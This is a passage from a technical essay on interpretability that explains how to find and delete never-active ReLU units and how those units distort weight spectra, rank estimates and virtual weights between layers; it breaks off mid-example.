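The reference data should include every kind of input the model receives in ordinary use, including the beginnings of texts. Voita and colleagues found units that fired only at the first few token positions, regardless of the text's content. They also left the begin-of-sentence marker out of one analysis because it caused most of the activations of many units. Someone who took reference texts from the middle of documents, or dropped the first token, would list such units as never active, even though the model may use them at the start of every text.

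### Why deletion is exact

A listed unit has h = 0 on every reference input, so the term hu that it adds to the layer's output is zero. The other units keep their rows, biases and columns, so their terms don't change. Removing the listed units therefore leaves the layer's output the same on each reference input.

A single list of never-active units from the original network is enough to delete them from all the layers at once. Deleting these units from the first layer doesn't change the inputs to the second layer, so the same second-layer units are still never active, and so on up to the output.

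Removing never-active units can change the last digits of the network's outputs, because computers add the remaining terms in a different order once the matrices change shape. With 32-bit numbers, differences of around one part in a million are normal. Larger differences usually mean a mistake, such as deleting one unit's row and a different unit's column. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen live units is a useful control, because it should change the outputs a lot. If it doesn't, the program is probably not using the edited matrices.

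Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, made a comparison of this kind during training. Their main model was a six-layer transformer with 32,768 ReLU units per layer, trained for 1 million steps. At step 50,000 they recorded which units fired on a batch of 8,192 tokens and forced the others, about 30% of the total, to zero for the rest of the run. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from runs without the mask, but performance collapsed when they masked the same share of units at random. This test is looser than comparing outputs, but unlike the algebra, it covers the possibility that silent units would have started firing later in training. Preventing them from doing so apparently didn't hurt the model.

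A narrower network might not have trained equally well. Wild and Anderson also trained a second model, giving each layer only as many units as the first model had used. It performed substantially worse, and a similar share of its units were idle, with only 1,364 of 7,455 used in the first layer.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that every unit in the last block of ViT-L/16, a transformer image classifier, was dead, and that the classifier was just as accurate with the whole layer deleted. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal outputs, because the scores for each label can change without changing which label scores highest. Vision transformers also normally use a smooth activation function, so their dead units may not output exactly zero.

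Setting the weights of the listed units to zero, like deleting the units, would leave the network's outputs unchanged. But the matrices would keep their original shape, which matters when fitting a distribution to their singular values.

### What silence on a sample proves

Suppose a unit fires on a fraction p of inputs, and the reference data are N independent draws from the same distribution. The chance that the unit stays silent on all of them is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

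p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a unit is silent on all N inputs, its firing rate is therefore below about 3/N at 95% confidence. No finite sample can bring the bound down to zero.

The bound applies to one unit chosen in advance. If all 2,048 units in a layer had a firing rate of 3/N, about 100 would be expected to stay silent by chance. For the bound to hold for all of them at once with 95% confidence, the 3 becomes ln(2,048/0.05), or about 10.6.

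| Independent samples, all silent | Bound for one unit | Bound for all 2,048 units at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 770 |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 94,000 |
| 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 1.9 million |

The last row has about as many tokens as Voita and colleagues used, and even its bound doesn't rule out a unit with a real function. In a training run of a trillion tokens, a unit that fires on 1 token in 6.7 million fires about 150,000 times, which gives it enough gradient to learn something.

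Tokens are not independent draws, so the real bound is weaker. A unit that responds to a phrase from contract law may fire dozens of times in one contract and nowhere else, so for that unit the number of independent samples is closer to the number of documents. If the 20 million tokens came in sequences of 2,048, there would be about 9,800 sequences, and finding no activation in any of them would only put the unit's rate below 1 sequence in 3,300. The data also have to come from the distribution the claim is about. A collection assembled for variety, like the one Voita and colleagues used, is good at activating units, but it isn't a random sample of the training text, so the bound applies only to that collection.

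Wild and Anderson's measurements show how much sample size can matter. At the end of training, an average of 42% of the units in the last layer were silent throughout a 512-token sequence, but only 4% were silent throughout a batch of 16 sequences. A list of never-active units made from one sequence would therefore have consisted mostly of live units. In the first layer, the share fell only from 88% to 87%, so most of the units that were silent on one sequence were silent on the whole batch.

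Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that 512 training images, or 2,048 for ImageNet, were enough to track dead filters. If each image counts as one sample, a filter that stays silent on all 512 has a firing rate below about 0.6%. That bound is adequate for pruning, where the aim is to keep accuracy, but someone reading weights may care about a filter that responds to 1 image in 1,000.

Researchers have the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which they train to break another network's activations into many rarely active features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts a feature as dead only if it stays inactive for 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens, so that rare features have time to fire. It treats the share of features inactive in a single batch as a noisy measure, because that share often includes rare features that aren't dead.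 It also defines a recovery rate, the share of features inactive in one window that fire in the next.

The recovery rate can also show whether the reference data is large enough. An analyst can list the units that stay silent on one half of the data and count how many fire on the other half. Because the weights no longer change, any unit that fires was already live, and the first half missed it. If 1% of the listed units fire on the second half, the first half was too small, and the list from all the data probably still contains some live units. Splitting the data by document or source helps make the halves as independent as possible.

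### A test from weights and biases alone

A unit provably never activates if its bias is below −‖w‖R, where ‖w‖ is the length of its input weight vector and R is the greatest length an input can have. Applying this test to a real network requires a value for R.

Many transformers normalize the input to each MLP layer so that its squared entries average 1. An input with 512 entries then has a length of √512, or about 22.6. In the example layer, ‖w‖ is about 0.45 at initialization, so a unit passes the test only if its bias is below about −10.2. Biases usually start at zero. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003, a bias would have to move in the same direction for about 34,000 steps to reach that value, and it stops moving once the unit stops activating. If weight decay has shrunk the weights to 5% of their initial length, the threshold is only about −0.5.

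The test is strict because it allows for an input that points exactly along w, which may never occur. For an input of length 22.6 in a random direction, w·x is typically around ±0.45, so a unit with a bias of −2.3 is five standard deviations away from firing. Such a unit could be inactive on every real input, but the test cannot confirm this until decay has cut its weights to about 22% of their initial length. The test therefore works mainly on units that died early in a run with substantial decay.

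To pass the test, a unit must have a ratio of −b to ‖w‖ above 22.6. Decay raises this ratio only if it applies to the weights and not to the bias. If decay shrinks both at the same rate, the ratio stays where it was when the unit died, so a unit that failed the test then will always fail it.

The test can't succeed without biases. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) describes how, when b is zero, the inputs on which a unit is dead form a cone with its tip at the origin. Whether the unit fires then depends only on the input's direction, and some direction makes it fire unless all its weights are zero. The layers that Cetin and colleagues write out have no bias terms, so no bound on input length could identify their dead units.

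Normalization layers often multiply each entry by a learned gain and sometimes add a learned offset. In that case, before applying the test, the analyst should add w·(offset) to the bias and then multiply each input weight by the gain for its entry.

The test becomes sharper if all the layer's inputs are positive or zero, as when they come directly from another ReLU layer. Negative weights can then only lower the sum, so we can replace ‖w‖ with the length of the vector of positive weights alone. If the bias and all the weights are negative, the unit never activates, however large the inputs are. *Stably Unactivated Neurons in ReLU Neural Networks* (Brownlowe, Cornwell and colleagues, 2024) gives the chance of this in a randomly initialized network as 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹ for a unit with n inputs, which is 1 in 2,048 for ten inputs and negligible for 512. Training can make it much more likely, since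 the dead units that Whitaker and Whitley plotted had mostly negative weights. In a transformer, however, the inputs to an MLP layer can have either sign, so the sharper test doesn't apply.

Researchers who verify and compress networks use stronger versions of this test. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) calls a unit stably inactive if its sum is at most zero for every valid input. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) likewise assumes bounded inputs, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. For a first-layer unit, the exact maximum of the sum over such images is the bias plus its positive weights. The maximum is harder to find for deeper units, because earlier layers determine which combinations of values can reach them.

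*Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) notes that deciding whether a unit is stable over an input space is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* adds that solving an optimization problem for each unit does not scale to large networks. The 2023 paper uses a method that takes less computation, which is to compute upper and lower limits for each unit's sum using linear approximations of the ReLU. A unit never fires if its upper limit is zero or less, but it may or may not fire if that limit is positive. For a language model, whose inputs are long sequences of tokens that pass through attention layers, these limits would probably be too loose to identify many never-active units.

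### Indirect signs in the weights

Without data, an analyst might try to identify never-active units from the weights alone. Two obvious signs to check are a small weight norm, since weight decay shrinks the weights of these units, and weights close to their values in the initial checkpoint, since a unit that never fires gets no gradient from the loss.

A small weight norm doesn't reliably identify never-active units, because active units can have small norms and never-active units can have large ones. Brownlowe and colleagues recall that scaling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias and inversely scaling its output weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Unit 1 of the three-unit layer has input weights (1, 0) and output weights (1, 1). Changing these to (0.01, 0) and (100, 100) would make the unit look almost dead from its input weights without changing what it does. The product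 of the two lengths, ‖w‖‖u‖, stays the same under this rescaling, so it's a better measure than either length alone. It still misses every never-active unit in a network trained without decay, and most of them when decay is weak. With a decay coefficient of 0.01 and 100,000 steps, even a unit that never fired keeps 74% of both lengths.

Comparing the weights with the initial checkpoint identifies units that were silent from the start, if the developer has published it, but misses units that learned something before they died. Wild and Anderson measured the size of both groups. In the first layer of their model, 97% of the units fired on the first training batch, and 84% of all units fired on that batch but were silent at the end. Only about 3% were silent both times. A search for unchanged weights would therefore find at most 3% of the units, although 87% ended up silent. In the other layers,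 between 0.3% and 7% of the units were silent both times.

Inactivity on the first batch does not reliably show that a unit will stay inactive. In the last layer, 12.5% of the units were inactive on the first batch, but nearly all of those were active by the end. Wild and Anderson suggest that changes in the earlier layers may activate these units.

Units that died late in training cause the most trouble because their weights look just like those of live units. These weights have had little time to decay and have moved far from their initial values.

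If the developer saved two checkpoints from late in training, comparing them should reveal never-active units. Under SGD or AdamW, a unit that received no gradient between the checkpoints will have kept the direction of its input and output weights, apart from rounding, while a live unit's weights will have shifted slightly. The comparison effectively tests each unit on all the training data used between the checkpoints, which is a billion tokens for 1,000 steps of a million tokens each. This is a derivation from the zero gradients of silent units, not a measured result. The method would not work under Adam with an L2 penalty, which changes the direction of the weights as they shrink, and it would miss a unit that died after the first checkpoint.

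### Silence across different kinds of text

If silent units mostly responded to rare patterns, some of them should activate on a different kind of text. The best available test of this is in *Aurora* (June 2026), where Dewulf and colleagues ran Rnj-1, an open-weight model with 8.3 billion parameters, on two datasets of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. On each dataset they found between 5,626 and 5,633 dead neurons among the 524,288 in the model's MLP layers, and 99.7% of the dead neurons they found were dead on all four datasets.

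The table gives 99.8% or 99.9%, depending on the dataset. This agrees with the 99.7% if that figure counts every neuron that was dead on at least one dataset, while the table treats each dataset's dead neurons separately.

Dewulf and colleagues conclude that these neurons contribute little to the network's computation and are not just specialized for a type of data that was absent. This supports the idea that a list of inactive units made from one kind of text will mostly hold for another. However, the units in Rnj-1 are gated, and the gate passes through the smooth function GELU, so unlike never-active ReLU units, they rarely output exactly zero.

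The criterion for calling a neuron dead also differs. Dewulf and colleagues froze the weights and accumulated gradients for 1,000 steps, as an optimizer would. They called a neuron dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average in both input matrices and its root-mean-square output over 100 steps was below 5% of the layer's median. Leverage measures how large an update Muon would give the neuron.

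An average of this kind can hide a unit that fires rarely but strongly. If a unit's output is ten times the layer's median on 1 token in 100,000 and zero otherwise, its root mean square is about 3% of the median, which passes the output test. Some units could therefore still have a rare function, even though agreement across datasets is very high. The recorded maximum would reveal such a unit the first time it fired.

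Dewulf and colleagues call their results on open-weight models preliminary. They note that, after training, a dead neuron is hard to tell from one that represents a stable feature, because both receive little gradient. In the later layers of Rnj-1, they found a substantial percentage of neurons with low leverage but large outputs. An analyst who identified dead neurons by update size alone would delete these and damage the model.

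### Units that might fire on unfamiliar inputs

The most serious objection to deletion is that a listed unit may fire on some input missing from the reference data, as unit 3 does on (0, 1). On that input, the smaller layer outputs (0, 0) whatever p and q are. Someone auditing a model for misbehaviour might care most about such inputs, and deleting the unit would remove part of what they were looking for.

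Restricting the claim to the reference data partly answers the objection. This is enough for most questions about what a model learned, because training did not shape a silent unit's response to inputs that never occurred in training. It does not help with questions about how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

The analyst should keep the original matrices and a list of the deleted units, and report each result both with and without those units. A pattern that appears in both versions does not depend on the deletion. If a pattern appears only in the full matrices, it comes from units that did nothing on the reference data, and the analyst should report that. Anyone who runs the original network on new data can also check whether any listed unit fires, and add it back if so. Units that came close to firing on the reference data should be watched most closely.

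The list is valid only for the weights that produced it. Whitaker and Whitley reactivated dead units by removing some of their input connections, and fine-tuning or editing an earlier layer could also reactivate units by changing their inputs. Experiments that overwrite activations in one layer to see the effect on the next could do so too, because the new activations may be unlike any that the reference data produces. After such a change, the analyst needs to repeat the first two steps of the procedure.

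### Whether the analysis still rests on weights alone

This filter reintroduces a dependence on a dataset, which some people read weights to avoid. The list of never-active units depends on both the network and the data, so conclusions from the smaller matrices no longer cover "every context", as conclusions from the weights alone were supposed to.

When data are used to find never-active units, they only determine which units to include, with one yes-or-no answer per unit. The analyst then reads the weights of the remaining units without any data, so a gap in the dataset can cause an error only by removing a unit that should have stayed. In activation-based work, the data determine what each unit seems to mean, so a gap can change the interpretation of any unit. The yes-or-no answers also seem fairly stable. Their agreement across four datasets in Rnj-1 is evidence for this, as is Wild and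 Anderson's mask, which they took from only 8,192 tokens and applied for 950,000 further training steps without harm.

The training data may not be available. Dewulf and colleagues knew of no open-weight model trained with Muon whose training data were also open, so they used public datasets instead. The list of never-active units then depends on how closely the substitute data resemble the original. Using varied sources helps somewhat, because a unit comes off the list if it fires even once.

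The norm test needs no data, and any unit it finds is silent on every possible input. In a network that has biases and was trained for a long time with strong weight decay, the test may find many of the never-active units. Their weights will already be small, however, so removing them changes the matrices little. The units that distort the matrices most have kept weights of ordinary size, and finding them requires either reference data or checkpoints from training.

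## Effect on the singular values of weight matrices

The rows of never-active units raise the singular values of W_in. The largest values change little, but the smallest can rise from zero to the level that random weights produce. A layer can then seem to use every direction of its input when its active units use only a few, and noise from the never-active rows can hide weak learned structure.

### What analysts read from a weight spectrum

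The weight spectrum is the list of a matrix's singular values. Analysts often compare it with the spectrum of a matrix of random numbers. Take a matrix with n rows and d columns, where n is at least d, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When n and d are large, nearly all its singular values lie between

s₋ = σ(√n − √d) and s₊ = σ(√n + √d)

and their density between these two edges is

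p(s) = √((s₊² − s²)(s² − s₋²)) / (π d σ² s)

This is the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. At the start of training, W_in in the example layer has 2,048 rows, 512 columns and σ = 0.02, so its singular values run from about 0.45 to 1.36.

Analysts treat the values inside this range, called the bulk, as noise left over from the random starting weights, and those above s₊ as structure the network learned. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, describe the random matrix as a "zero information hypothesis", so departures from it are signs of learning.

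The spectrum also gives estimates of a layer's rank, the number of directions it uses. The strict rank is the number of singular values above zero. In practice, analysts count the values above a small cutoff or above s₊, or use a smoother measure. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) uses two of these smoother measures. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. Both equal r for a matrix with r equal nonzero singular values and the rest zero.

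Some analysts treat full rank as a sign that a layer is well trained. *SETOL* (2025) holds that a well-trained rectangular layer should have no zero singular values and show no "rank collapse". A block of random rows that the network never uses would be enough for a layer to pass that check.

### How never-active rows enter the spectrum

Let L be the matrix of live rows of W_in and D the matrix of never-active rows. For any vector v of length 1,

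|W_in v|² = |Lv|² + |Dv|²

because each row contributes its own squared term. In matrix form, W_inᵀW_in = LᵀL + DᵀD. The squared singular values of W_in are the eigenvalues of the left side. Whatever v is, |Dv|² lies between the smallest and the largest squared singular value of D, so adding D raises each squared singular value by an amount in that range:

s_k(L)² + s_min(D)² ≤ s_k(W_in)² ≤ s_k(L)² + s_max(D)²

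Here s_k is the k-th largest singular value, for k from 1 to d. This is a case of Weyl's inequality. If D has fewer than d rows, then |Dv| = 0 for some direction v, so s_min(D) is zero and a singular value may stay the same.

In the three-unit layer, the live rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) have singular values of 1.62 and 0.62. The never-active row (−3, 1) has a squared length of 10, so D has squared singular values of 10 and 0. With all three rows, W_in has singular values of 3.38 and 1.26. The squared singular values rise from 2.62 to 11.42 and from 0.38 to 1.58, both within the bounds. Their sum rises by exactly 10.

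The same argument applies to W_out, with columns in place of rows. W_out W_outᵀ is a sum of one term for each unit, including each never-active unit.

### The example layer

In the example layer, the never-active block has 1,024 rows and 512 columns. If its weights are still at their random starting values, its singular values range from 0.02 × (32 − 22.6), about 0.19, to 0.02 × (32 + 22.6), about 1.09. Each squared singular value of W_in is therefore between 0.035 and 1.19 higher than the corresponding one for the live rows alone. In a typical direction, the increase is 1,024 × 0.02², or about 0.41.

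The addition applies to squares, so it matters most for small values. A live singular value of 5 rises to between 5.00 and 5.12, while one of 0.5 could rise to between 0.53 and 1.20.

Suppose the live units depend on only 100 of the 512 input directions, so that L has 100 nonzero singular values and 412 zeros. The never-active block has no zero singular values, so the full matrix has rank 512. If the 100 live values are much larger than the noise, the other 412 come from the never-active rows alone and lie between about 0.23 and 1.05. The live rows contain no noise, but an analyst who saw only the spectrum would find 100 large values above a noisy bulk and might conclude that the layer was still mostly in its random starting state.

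Weight decay shrinks the bulk without removing it. If decay has reduced the never-active weights to 5% of their starting size, the block's singular values run from about 0.01 to 0.05. This is a low floor, but the rank is still 512. The following table gives the measures of rank when the 100 live singular values all equal 2:

| Measure | Live rows only | All rows, no decay | All rows, never-active weights at 5% |
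|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above zero | 100 | 512 | 512 |
| Singular values above 0.1 | 100 | 512 | 100 |
| Effective rank | 100 | about 415 | about 135 |
| Stable rank | 100 | about 130 | about 100 |

Stable rank is the most robust measure here because it uses squared singular values, and the never-active block holds only about a third of the total squared weight. It is less robust when the live rows' singular values are uneven. If one of them were 5 and the other 99 were 1, the stable rank would be about 5 for the live rows and about 13 for the full matrix.

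Counting singular values above a cutoff works only if the cutoff falls between the small values left by never-active units and the larger values from active ones. *SMoA* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, defines numerical rank as the number of singular values above a threshold ε and concludes that pretrained transformer matrices are close to full rank. In the example layer after decay, ε = 0.001 gives a rank of 512 and ε = 0.1 gives 100. Longer training with strong decay would remove this ambiguity, because a never-active block that had shrunk as much as OLMoE's unused embedding rows would fall below any sensible cutoff.

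To isolate what the never-active rows add, the example assumes that live rows have lost all their starting noise and never-active rows have kept all of theirs. In a real network, live rows would usually keep some of this noise without weight decay, and both kinds of row would lose most of it with strong decay.

### Never-active rows that are not random

The range from 0.19 to 1.09 applies if the never-active weights are independent random numbers. Units that died during training may have weights with a common pattern, which can make the block's largest singular value much higher.

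The negative skew that Whitaker and Whitley saw in dead units is an example. Suppose the 1,024 never-active rows have an average weight of −0.01, half a standard deviation below zero. This shared average adds a single direction with a singular value of 0.01 × √(1,024 × 512), or about 7.2. The inequality still holds, but s_max(D)² rises from 1.19 to more than 50.

This is worse than a raised noise floor, because a singular value of 7 is far above any noise edge for this layer. An analyst who treats outliers as learned structure would take its direction for one of the most important in the matrix. Training did produce the pattern, but the pattern silenced the units and has no effect on the layer's output for the reference data. This skew is less likely in a transformer's MLP layers, but units that died together could still share some other direction.

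### Noise thresholds

Random rows can also hide learned structure. Suppose that the live rows contain one learned direction that would have the singular value θ if there were no noise. With n rows of noise of standard deviation σ, the observed singular value s follows

s² = θ² + (n + d)σ² + ndσ⁴/θ²

as long as θ is larger than σ(nd)^¼. Below that limit, the learned direction does not stand out from the bulk at all. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use an equivalent formula, which solves for θ, to estimate how well a truncated matrix matches the learned part.

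Now suppose the live rows of the example layer also contain noise with σ = 0.02. The detection limit is 0.54 for the 1,024 live rows alone and rises to 0.64 when the never-active rows are included, because n is then 2,048. A learned direction with θ = 0.6 would barely show up in the live rows and would not be detectable in the full matrix. A stronger direction, with θ = 1, gives an observed singular value of 1.30 in the live rows, 19% above their noise edge of 1.09. In the full matrix it gives 1.48, only 9% above the edge of 1.36.

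Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, use this relation to shift large singular values back down to where they would be without noise, and they set small ones to zero. Their formula lacks a factor of 1/√2 that Nishikawa and colleagues include. Without it, the correction would change a matrix's singular values even when there is no noise. The correction can recover the strength of a direction that still stands out in the full matrix, but it cannot recover a direction that the extra noise has hidden.

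### Why to delete rows before fitting

Setting the never-active rows to zero gives the same singular values as deleting them, because a zero row adds nothing to W_inᵀW_in. But the fitted distribution differs, because both of its edges depend on n, the number of rows. An analyst who zeroes the rows but still counts them in n will therefore fit the wrong distribution.

Suppose again that the 1,024 live rows are random with σ = 0.02, and that the analyst has set the other 1,024 rows to zero:

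| Calculation | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| Rows deleted: n = 1,024, σ = 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.09 |
| Rows zeroed: n = 2,048, σ = 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Rows zeroed: n = 2,048, σ estimated from all entries | 0.32 | 0.96 |

In the middle row, the analyst knows σ from the network's initialization. A learned singular value of 1.2 would then count as noise. In the last row, the analyst estimates σ from the matrix itself. The zeros lower the estimate from 0.02 to 0.014, so the upper edge is too low, and about 7% of the purely random singular values (36 of 512) would count as learned structure.

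With the wrong n, no value of σ matches both edges, because the ratio of the upper edge to the lower one depends only on n/d. That ratio is 3 for a matrix with four times as many rows as columns and 5.8 for one with twice as many.

If the analyst keeps the never-active rows, the fit may be poor even with the correct n. After decay, these rows have a lower noise level than live rows, and a matrix that mixes two noise levels does not follow a single Marchenko–Pastur curve. The analyst would need to fit the two groups separately.

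### What published fits have found

Thamm and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 512 units on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Before training, the singular values of the second hidden layer's weight matrix followed the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. After training, a few were larger than any in the initial random matrix, but the bulk followed a modified version of the distribution with similar parameters. The gaps between neighbouring singular values also matched the predictions of random matrix theory. The researchers concluded that most of the weight matrix is still random after training and that the learned information is in a few large singular values and their vectors.

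Their results are compatible with a large share of never-active units. They trained these networks without an L2 penalty, so any unit that was never active would have kept its starting weights exactly. Whitaker and Whitley also trained a similar network on CIFAR-10, and about half of its units died. The training settings may have differed, so this is only a reason to check these networks for never-active units.

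The modified distribution could also hide a mixture of live and never-active rows. Thamm and colleagues set the lower edge to the smallest observed singular value and fit the upper edge and σ separately, which adds one free parameter to the strict distribution. They interpret this parameter as an estimate of the share of the spectrum that is still random. A matrix with changed live rows and unchanged never-active rows might fit the curve about as well as one whose rows had all changed a little.

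Staats and colleagues tested the noise interpretation by setting singular values to zero, starting with the smallest, and measuring accuracy. In their networks, which also used ReLU, accuracy depended only on the largest values. When some training labels were wrong, this filtering improved accuracy on new images, by up to 6% when they also shifted the large values. The experiment shows that the small values were unnecessary, but it doesn't show why, since removing directions that come mainly from never-active rows would be as harmless as removing leftover noise in live rows.

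Removing singular values can also activate a never-active unit. For example, a unit with input weights (1, −2) and no bias outputs zero on the input (1, 1). If removing a singular value eliminated the second input direction, the unit's weights would become (1, 0) and it would output 1. Deleting the never-active units before removing singular values avoids this problem.

More recent work uses similar fits to choose what to prune. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the noise edge in ReLU networks. In the first layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, one method put 226 of the 1,024 singular values above the edge and the other put 260. Their threshold also corrects for the finite size of the matrix, so the number of rows matters there too.

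Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, use the fit to decide how heavily to prune each layer. Layers that look random become candidates for heavier pruning, though they do not claim that every direction below the bulk's edge is noise. In the image transformer ViT-B/16, one matrix has 99.73% of its singular values in the bulk and another has 73%. The original network's accuracy was 85.11%. At 50% sparsity, removing the part of the matrix below the edge gave 82.57% after brief retraining, compared with 81.67% for removing the smallest weights. Their best method, which restores some of the pruned weights, reached 83.37%.

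Such a method would rate a layer with many random never-active rows as more random and so prune it more heavily. This is probably harmless for compression, since those rows can be removed safely. But the same fit would mislead someone who used it to measure how much the live units had learned.

Berlyand and colleagues also use data to bound the effect of removing a part R of a weight matrix. Their bound takes the largest entry of the product of R and the layer's input, averaged over the training examples with a factor for how sensitive the rest of the network is. This product includes an entry for every unit, before the activation function. A never-active unit with large removed weights could therefore make the bound much looser, even if the unit stayed inactive without those weights and the network's output didn't change. Deleting never-active units first would give a tighter bound.

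*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against treating the bulk as pure noise. It analyses only the attention matrices of 11 pretrained transformers. These matrices have no ReLU units, so never-active units cannot explain their bulk. In LLaMA-3-8B, setting 7,013 singular values below the threshold to zero in the value projections (one type of attention matrix) cut the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 66.0% to 25.4%, which is about chance level. *SMoA* also cites findings that removing small singular values can make a language model's predictions worse, especially after fine-tuning.

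However, the threshold that Dewage and colleagues use is probably too low. They estimate the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square matrix this is half the median, so the standard edge, at four times the variance, is twice the median. The true edge for a square random matrix is about six times the median, and about 31% of its squared singular values exceed twice the median. In LLaMA-2-7B, whose attention matrices are square, Dewage and colleagues count 34% to 37% of the values as outliers. Many of these may belong to the bulk, which would help explain why removing all the outliers from another model, Mistral-7B, reduced its performance almost to chance.

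In MLP layers, never-active units can also distort estimates based on the median singular value. In the example with 100 live directions, 412 of the 512 singular values come from never-active rows, and so does the median. The noise threshold for the whole layer would therefore drop as weight decay shrank the weights of units that never fire.

These analyses all use whole weight matrices, and none gives separate spectra for live and never-active units. The size of the effect in trained networks is therefore unmeasured, and the figures for the example layer are calculations.

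The closest precedents are theoretical. Everett uses a Marchenko–Pastur law to calculate how wide a ReLU layer must be at the start of training for its Jacobian, the matrix of output changes per input change, to have full rank. About half the units are active on any one input, so the layer needs at least twice as many units as inputs. The example layer has four times as many, but if half of them never fire and the rest each fire half the time, only about as many units as inputs are active at once, which is the minimum for full rank. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2024), in *Associative memory and dead neurons*, divide the state of a different kind of network into live and dead parts and show that the live part is enough to determine whether a steady state is stable. Neither paper examines the singular values of a trained layer after removing units that never fire.

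*Singular Values for ReLU Layers* (2018) defines "ReLU singular values", which reflect the ReLU and the bias as well as the weights. In the two networks it examines, these fall off more steeply than the ordinary singular values. Never-active units would contribute to this difference, but so would live units that are inactive on many inputs, so the difference does not measure the effect of never-active units alone.

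### Live units that barely change

A bulk can also look random because the live units, like the dead ones, have stayed close to their starting weights. Thamm and colleagues trained some networks in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights hardly move, and the spectrum of the second hidden layer remained almost unchanged. These networks still reached 50.4% accuracy on new images, compared with 55.2% under typical training. Resetting that layer to its starting weights reduced accuracy only to 42.3%.

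Recomputing the spectrum on the live rows alone separates the two explanations. The analyst also needs a control, because removing any rows narrows the bulk. A random selection of the same number of rows from the full matrix serves this purpose. For the example layer with no decay, the two explanations predict different bulks:

| Rows in the matrix | Noise only in never-active rows, live rows use 100 directions | Noise in all rows, live weights barely changed |
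|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 rows | 0.23 to 1.05 | 0.45 to 1.36 |
| The 1,024 live rows | No bulk | 0.19 to 1.09 |
| 1,024 rows chosen at random | 0.05 to 0.86 | 0.19 to 1.09 |

If the live rows have a much weaker bulk than the random selection, the never-active units account for much of the noise in the full matrix. If the two bulks are the same, never-active units are not a special source of noise. A real network will probably fall between these two cases, and the noise level fitted to the live rows then shows how much of the bulk those rows contribute.

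Even if a bulk of random-looking singular values remains in the live rows, this does not prove that training left those rows unchanged. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024) show in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion* that the randomness of training on small batches pushes the eigenvalues of WᵀW apart, which produces the same pattern of gaps as in a random matrix. They confirmed this in small generative models with 10 × 10 weight matrices, where the strength of the effect depended on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. Live weights could therefore move far from their starting values while the gaps between eigenvalues still look random.

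A saved copy of the starting weights W₀ would help distinguish these cases. Thamm and colleagues recommend analysing the difference W − W₀ when the weights have changed little, and found large singular values in that difference that the full matrix had masked.

The never-active rows also need to be deleted from W − W₀. Without decay, a unit that was inactive from the start has a row of zeros in W − W₀, so the fit uses the wrong number of rows. If decay has shrunk the unit's weights to 5% of their starting values, its row is −0.95 times the starting weights, so the subtraction puts back nearly all the noise that decay had removed. In the example layer, the singular values of the never-active block would run from 0.01 to 0.05 in W but from 0.18 to 1.04 in W − W₀.

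## Effect on virtual weights between layers

A unit in one MLP layer affects a unit in a later layer through two matrices, the earlier layer's W_out and the later layer's W_in. Analysts multiply the two matrices and read each entry of the product, called a virtual weight, as a direct connection between two units. The product also includes entries for never-active units. If half the units in each layer are never active, three quarters of the virtual weights involve at least one of them and have no effect on the network's output for the reference data.

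### How virtual weights work

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, and later layers take their input from that vector. Unit i of an earlier MLP layer adds hᵢuᵢ to the stream. A later unit j computes a weighted sum of the stream, so unit i changes that sum by

hᵢ · (wⱼ·uᵢ)

The factor wⱼ·uᵢ is the virtual weight from unit i to unit j. It is the same on every input, while hᵢ varies. All the virtual weights between two layers form the matrix

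V = W_in (later layer) × W_out (earlier layer)

which has one row for each later unit and one column for each earlier unit.

Units also have virtual weights to and from tokens. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, so the vector W_U uᵢ shows how much unit i directly raises or lowers each token's score. Multiplying a unit's input weights by the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network shows which tokens push the unit towards firing. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) calls the resulting list of tokens a de-embedding. For one component studied in GPT-2 small, the top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which come from mostly Polish surnames.

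Virtual weights cover only the direct path from one unit to another through the residual stream. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this path from those through attention heads, which move information between tokens, and those through other units. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, which multiplies all the virtual weights into that layer by a factor that varies with the input.

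### Silent sources and silent targets

Suppose a second layer follows the three-unit layer and takes y as its input. It has two units without biases, A with input weights (3, 1) and B with input weights (−4, −1). If unit 3 has output weights p = 100 and q = −100, the virtual weights are:

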